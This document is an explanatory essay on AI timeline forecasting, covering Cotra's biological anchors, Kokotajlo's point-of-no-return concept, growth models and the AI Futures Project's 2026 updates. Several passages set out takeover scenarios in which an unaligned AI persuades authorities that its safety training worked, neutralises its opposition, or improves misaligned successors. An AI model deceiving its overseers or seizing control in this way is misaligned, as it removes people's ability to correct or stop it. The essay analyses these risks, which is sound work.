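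The comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* include an example of this. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, gave a 65 percent chance that 12 OOMs would be enough and a 25 percent chance that six would. Kokotajlo guessed that this implied a median of about ten OOMs, entered that in Davidson's model, and got 2033. He has since recalled that when he first changed every parameter he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet, his median came out around 2030. If he remembers correctly, his early date never depended on the distribution alone.

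Some of Cotra's early critics had noticed the weak point. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that her complicated model depended on a few rough guesses. He mainly had Moore's Law in mind, but added that she had admitted doing very little research on algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research thought she was overconfident because she gave quantities such as algorithmic efficiency a single value instead of a range. Her model gave TAI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

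Alexander's critics don't accept that one bad number explains the failure. One argues that reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer, are the sort of new method that Yudkowsky expected to upset the forecast. Alexander does see a jump in 2024 in the length of the tasks AI could do, but thinks it was too small to explain an error this large. Another critic suspects that if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted some other figure until the date seemed respectable again. This can't be checked, but it fits poorly with what she did: she named algorithms as the part she had studied least and said she expected many readers to change her assumptions.

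David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific objection in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. To estimate how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain, Cotra relied partly on comparisons between human technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular. If he is right, 10^35 was a poorly supported median from the start, and correcting the growth rate doesn't fix that.

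## Which event to forecast, and what later forecasts adopted

Cotra's dates are for TAI, which she defines by its effect on economic growth. Kokotajlo thought forecasters should instead predict the point of no return (PONR), when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. AI might not take political control until years later. He focused on the PONR because someone planning a career in AI safety needs to know how long the work can still make a difference.

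He gives three examples of how it could already be too late:

- A developer has a superhuman agent, still confined, that nobody knows how to align, meaning to give it the goals its makers intend. Rivals will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weak, specialised AIs have spread through the economy. They are improving faster than safety methods, and they make so much money that any attempt to slow down meets too much political opposition.
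- AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made every question so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

Kokotajlo adds that influence may decline gradually over several years, and that this may have already begun. The idea is useful for planning, but it makes forecasts hard to score. In the last two examples, people would probably still be arguing about whether the point had passed.

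### The case against economic growth

Economic growth is much easier to measure, but Kokotajlo argues that it is only loosely connected to the PONR. Both are effects of AI, and each has its own delay:

- Growth speeds up when AI gains the abilities that growth requires and companies have had time to deploy them.
- The PONR comes when AI gains the abilities that can cause it and those abilities have had time to take effect.

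Anyone who uses growth as a stand-in must therefore argue that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo accepts that growth could speed up first, though he expected the opposite. He defines faster growth as a noticeable rise from about 3 percent a year to 9 percent or more.

In several of Kokotajlo's scenarios, people lose control to AI before it transforms the economy, because taking control requires less time or money. To replace workers everywhere, AI has to be cheaper than they are, and companies have to design products, build factories and push out established competitors. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth running to direct a political faction.

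An unaligned AI might not need that much power. It could persuade the authorities that the safety method used on it had worked and that its critics were paranoid, as some important people would be saying anyway. In another scenario, rival superpowers keep their best AI to themselves, so the balance of power changes while the world economy continues as before.

His historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks people elsewhere had passed their own point of no return well before then.

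This shows that a technological lead can decide who has power long before economic statistics reveal it. It can't show how often this happens, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also objected to the analogy, and Kokotajlo took his objection seriously.

Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the PONR. As Kokotajlo reports the argument, AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could deploy a system widely and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his mind.

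In a comment, Matthew Barnett, another forecaster, quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt as evidence for Kokotajlo's side. They describe how steam engines, electric dynamos and computers required costly reorganisation before they raised productivity. Such a technology may reduce output at first. This supports a long delay before growth, although Christiano argues that AI could be an exception. It doesn't show how soon people would lose control.

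In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander later gave a 50 percent chance that AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields will arrive less than four years after AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge work. He expects the earlier AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy. If he is right, superhuman AI will probably arrive while companies are still adopting its predecessors. Growth could still speed up before they finish adopting them, so Christiano could be right too.

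By December 2026 AI could do tasks that take people hours, but world economic growth was nowhere near 9 percent. Kokotajlo's delay between AI capability and economic growth would explain this, but a simpler explanation is that AI isn't yet capable enough to speed up world growth. Neither explanation settles his dispute with Christiano about whether growth or the point of no return (PONR) comes first.

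### How fast is a takeoff?

Kokotajlo makes the same complaint about measuring takeoff, the period in which AI goes from powerful to vastly more powerful. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo preferred to ask what the world is like just before the PONR:

- whether smaller failures have given people a warning
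- whether the important AIs differ from one another
- whether many people are worried
- whether several projects share the lead
- whether technology has already made the world strange

Kokotajlo illustrates the difference with an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought but is clever enough to neutralise its opposition soon after a government builds it. The takeoff is therefore fast in the sense he cares about. But the AI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, which makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's definition.

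Kokotajlo admits that his definition has no precise test. He would rather work to sharpen a definition that captures what matters than use a precise one that doesn't. This is reasonable when people are deciding what to prepare for, but it makes it harder to check whose forecast was right.

### A date from the growth curve

Despite these objections, Kokotajlo worked out what one growth model implied about TAI. David Roodman had fitted it to estimates of world output over the past ten thousand years. Growth has tended to rise along with output, so the fitted curve keeps getting steeper until output becomes infinite, in 2047 on the median path. Roodman doesn't believe this literally. Kokotajlo used a ruler on the graph to turn the curve into a date for TAI:

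1. On the median path, output reaches ten times its 2019 level in about 2040.
2. Between 2037 and 2040, the path covers a ninth of the distance from 1,000 to 1,000,000 on the graph's scale. That is a third of an OOM, and 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15, so output roughly doubles.
3. Under Cotra's definition, if TAI arrives in a given year, the economy more than doubles within four years. A doubling that starts in 2037 therefore puts TAI at about 2037.

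About 10 percent of the model's simulated paths approach infinity by 2037, and 20 percent by 2040. Kokotajlo moved these dates earlier by the same ten years, which gave a 10 percent chance of TAI by 2027 and a 20 percent chance by 2030. He called this extrapolation perhaps too hasty.

Kokotajlo trusted Cotra's model more than Roodman's because Cotra's uses information about AI itself. Economic growth is an effect of AI, so he compared using growth to forecast AI to using a graph of temperatures to forecast fossil fuel use. Roodman's model also has a poor record. It underestimated growth before 1970 and has overestimated it since, so its predicted date for infinite output keeps getting later.

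| Data up to | Predicted year of infinite output | Change from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | 2014 | – |
| 1990 | 2022 | 8 years later |
| 2000 | 2031 | 9 years later |
| 2010 | 2038 | 7 years later |
| 2019 | 2047 | 9 years later |

Adding 39 more years of data moved the date 33 years later, so in 2019 it was still 28 years away. Kokotajlo suggested moving the median for TAI well beyond 2037 and making the distribution much wider. Slow growth would probably continue and keep delaying the date, but TAI itself could end the slow growth at any time.

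Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Roodman's, found a deeper problem with the model, which was that its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7 percent, twice the recent world average. When he forced the model to start from 3.5 percent, the date when growth reaches 30 percent a year moved from 2043 to about 2075.

Davidson thinks growth sped up in the past because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they got richer. Advanced AI could restore it, since a richer world could run more AIs. But Roodman's model assumes the loop is already working, so it can't predict when AI will restart it.

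### From growth to abilities

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast for TAI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). She gave TAI a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what would count as transformative, the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress. The second reason resembles Kokotajlo's doubts about long horizons, but that doesn't show that he persuaded her.

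Davidson's 2023 extension of Bio Anchors added a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research that improves AI. He measured takeoff from when AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them, and his central estimate was about three years. Astral Codex Ten found that Davidson, like Cotra, came close on spending and the price of computation but made the same error she did about algorithms.

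Experienced forecasters still disagreed widely in November 2023. In a dialogue that month, Kokotajlo, by then at OpenAI, debated Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. They estimated when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people could do fully remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Two cruxes were how well AI would transfer what it had learned to unfamiliar kinds of work and how much it would speed up its own development. Their question was about what AI *could* do, so slow adoption by employers wouldn't affect the answer. This removes one of the delays that made growth a poor measure for Kokotajlo.

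### Forecasting by telling a story

Kokotajlo had meanwhile tried another way to forecast in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which described the next five years one at a time, in concrete detail. He anticipated training runs costing over $100 million, models that reason step by step, the boom in chatbots and American controls on chip exports. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022.

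He also expected AI propaganda to do more damage than it has. According to the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the *AI 2027* team has acknowledged that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". This matters for the point of no return because persuasion tools were one of Kokotajlo's three ways to reach it.

The success of the 2021 story influenced Kokotajlo's later work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists trends, wargames, experience at OpenAI and previous forecasting successes among the things that informed its scenario. The scenario follows AI progress month by month until AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo considered it more speculative than the 2021 story, which mostly extended existing trends and stopped before anything so drastic.

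Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. The authors later added a note saying that 2027 was the most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

A detailed scenario can be checked as events unfold. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. A critic in Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the graders' own numbers, AI had sped up research only 17 percent as much as they had predicted. A reply from the *AI 2027* side noted that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken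 the scenario.

### Kokotajlo's dates

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, collects Kokotajlo's earlier dates in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table adds the group's forecasts from later in 2026.

| When he made the forecast | Event | Median or likely date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | AI matches humans | About 2070 |
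| Early 2020 | AI matches humans | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | Point of no return | 2030 |
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 |
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 |

The project inferred the first two dates from the probabilities he gave for 2040. It also plots the November 2020 figure as an AGI forecast, although he was forecasting the PONR, which he thought could come years before other milestones. Part of the apparent drop from 2050 to 2030 may therefore reflect the change in the event being forecast. The same caution applies to the last two rows, because AI could automate programming or research before it could do everything else.

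Kokotajlo was one of several prominent forecasters who moved their dates later during 2025, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. It also found that he and his colleague Eli Lifland moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

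The shorter dates fit the wider record of AI forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly.

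### What replaced the biological anchors?

The AI Futures Project still estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires, but it no longer bases the estimate on brains or evolution. At first it used time horizons, the length of the software tasks AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. But nobody knows what length corresponds to replacing all programmers. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures: the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

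Uplift gives a simple calculation. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

and that leads to the spring of 2028. The starting point matters a lot. A METR study had found speed-ups of between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would add about a year.

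All three measures gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The measures are only partly independent, since the same people chose the inputs to each, and AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

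Forecasting revenue brings back an economic measure but avoids much of Kokotajlo's old complaint, because one company's sales can grow severalfold in a year while world output barely changes. The forecast therefore depends much less on how long AI takes to transform the rest of the economy.

The dates moved again three months later. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by then.

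All the authors, including Kokotajlo, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 with METR's current speed-up, and a later date if a smaller speed-up in May is also included. The authors call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new dates, so those dates depend heavily on an estimate with a wide range.

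They argue that companies should pause or slow down before reaching this milestone, because a misaligned AI researcher that improves its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. Kokotajlo gave a similar reason in 2020 for forecasting the date of the PONR, but automated research is much easier to recognise than the PONR when it happens.
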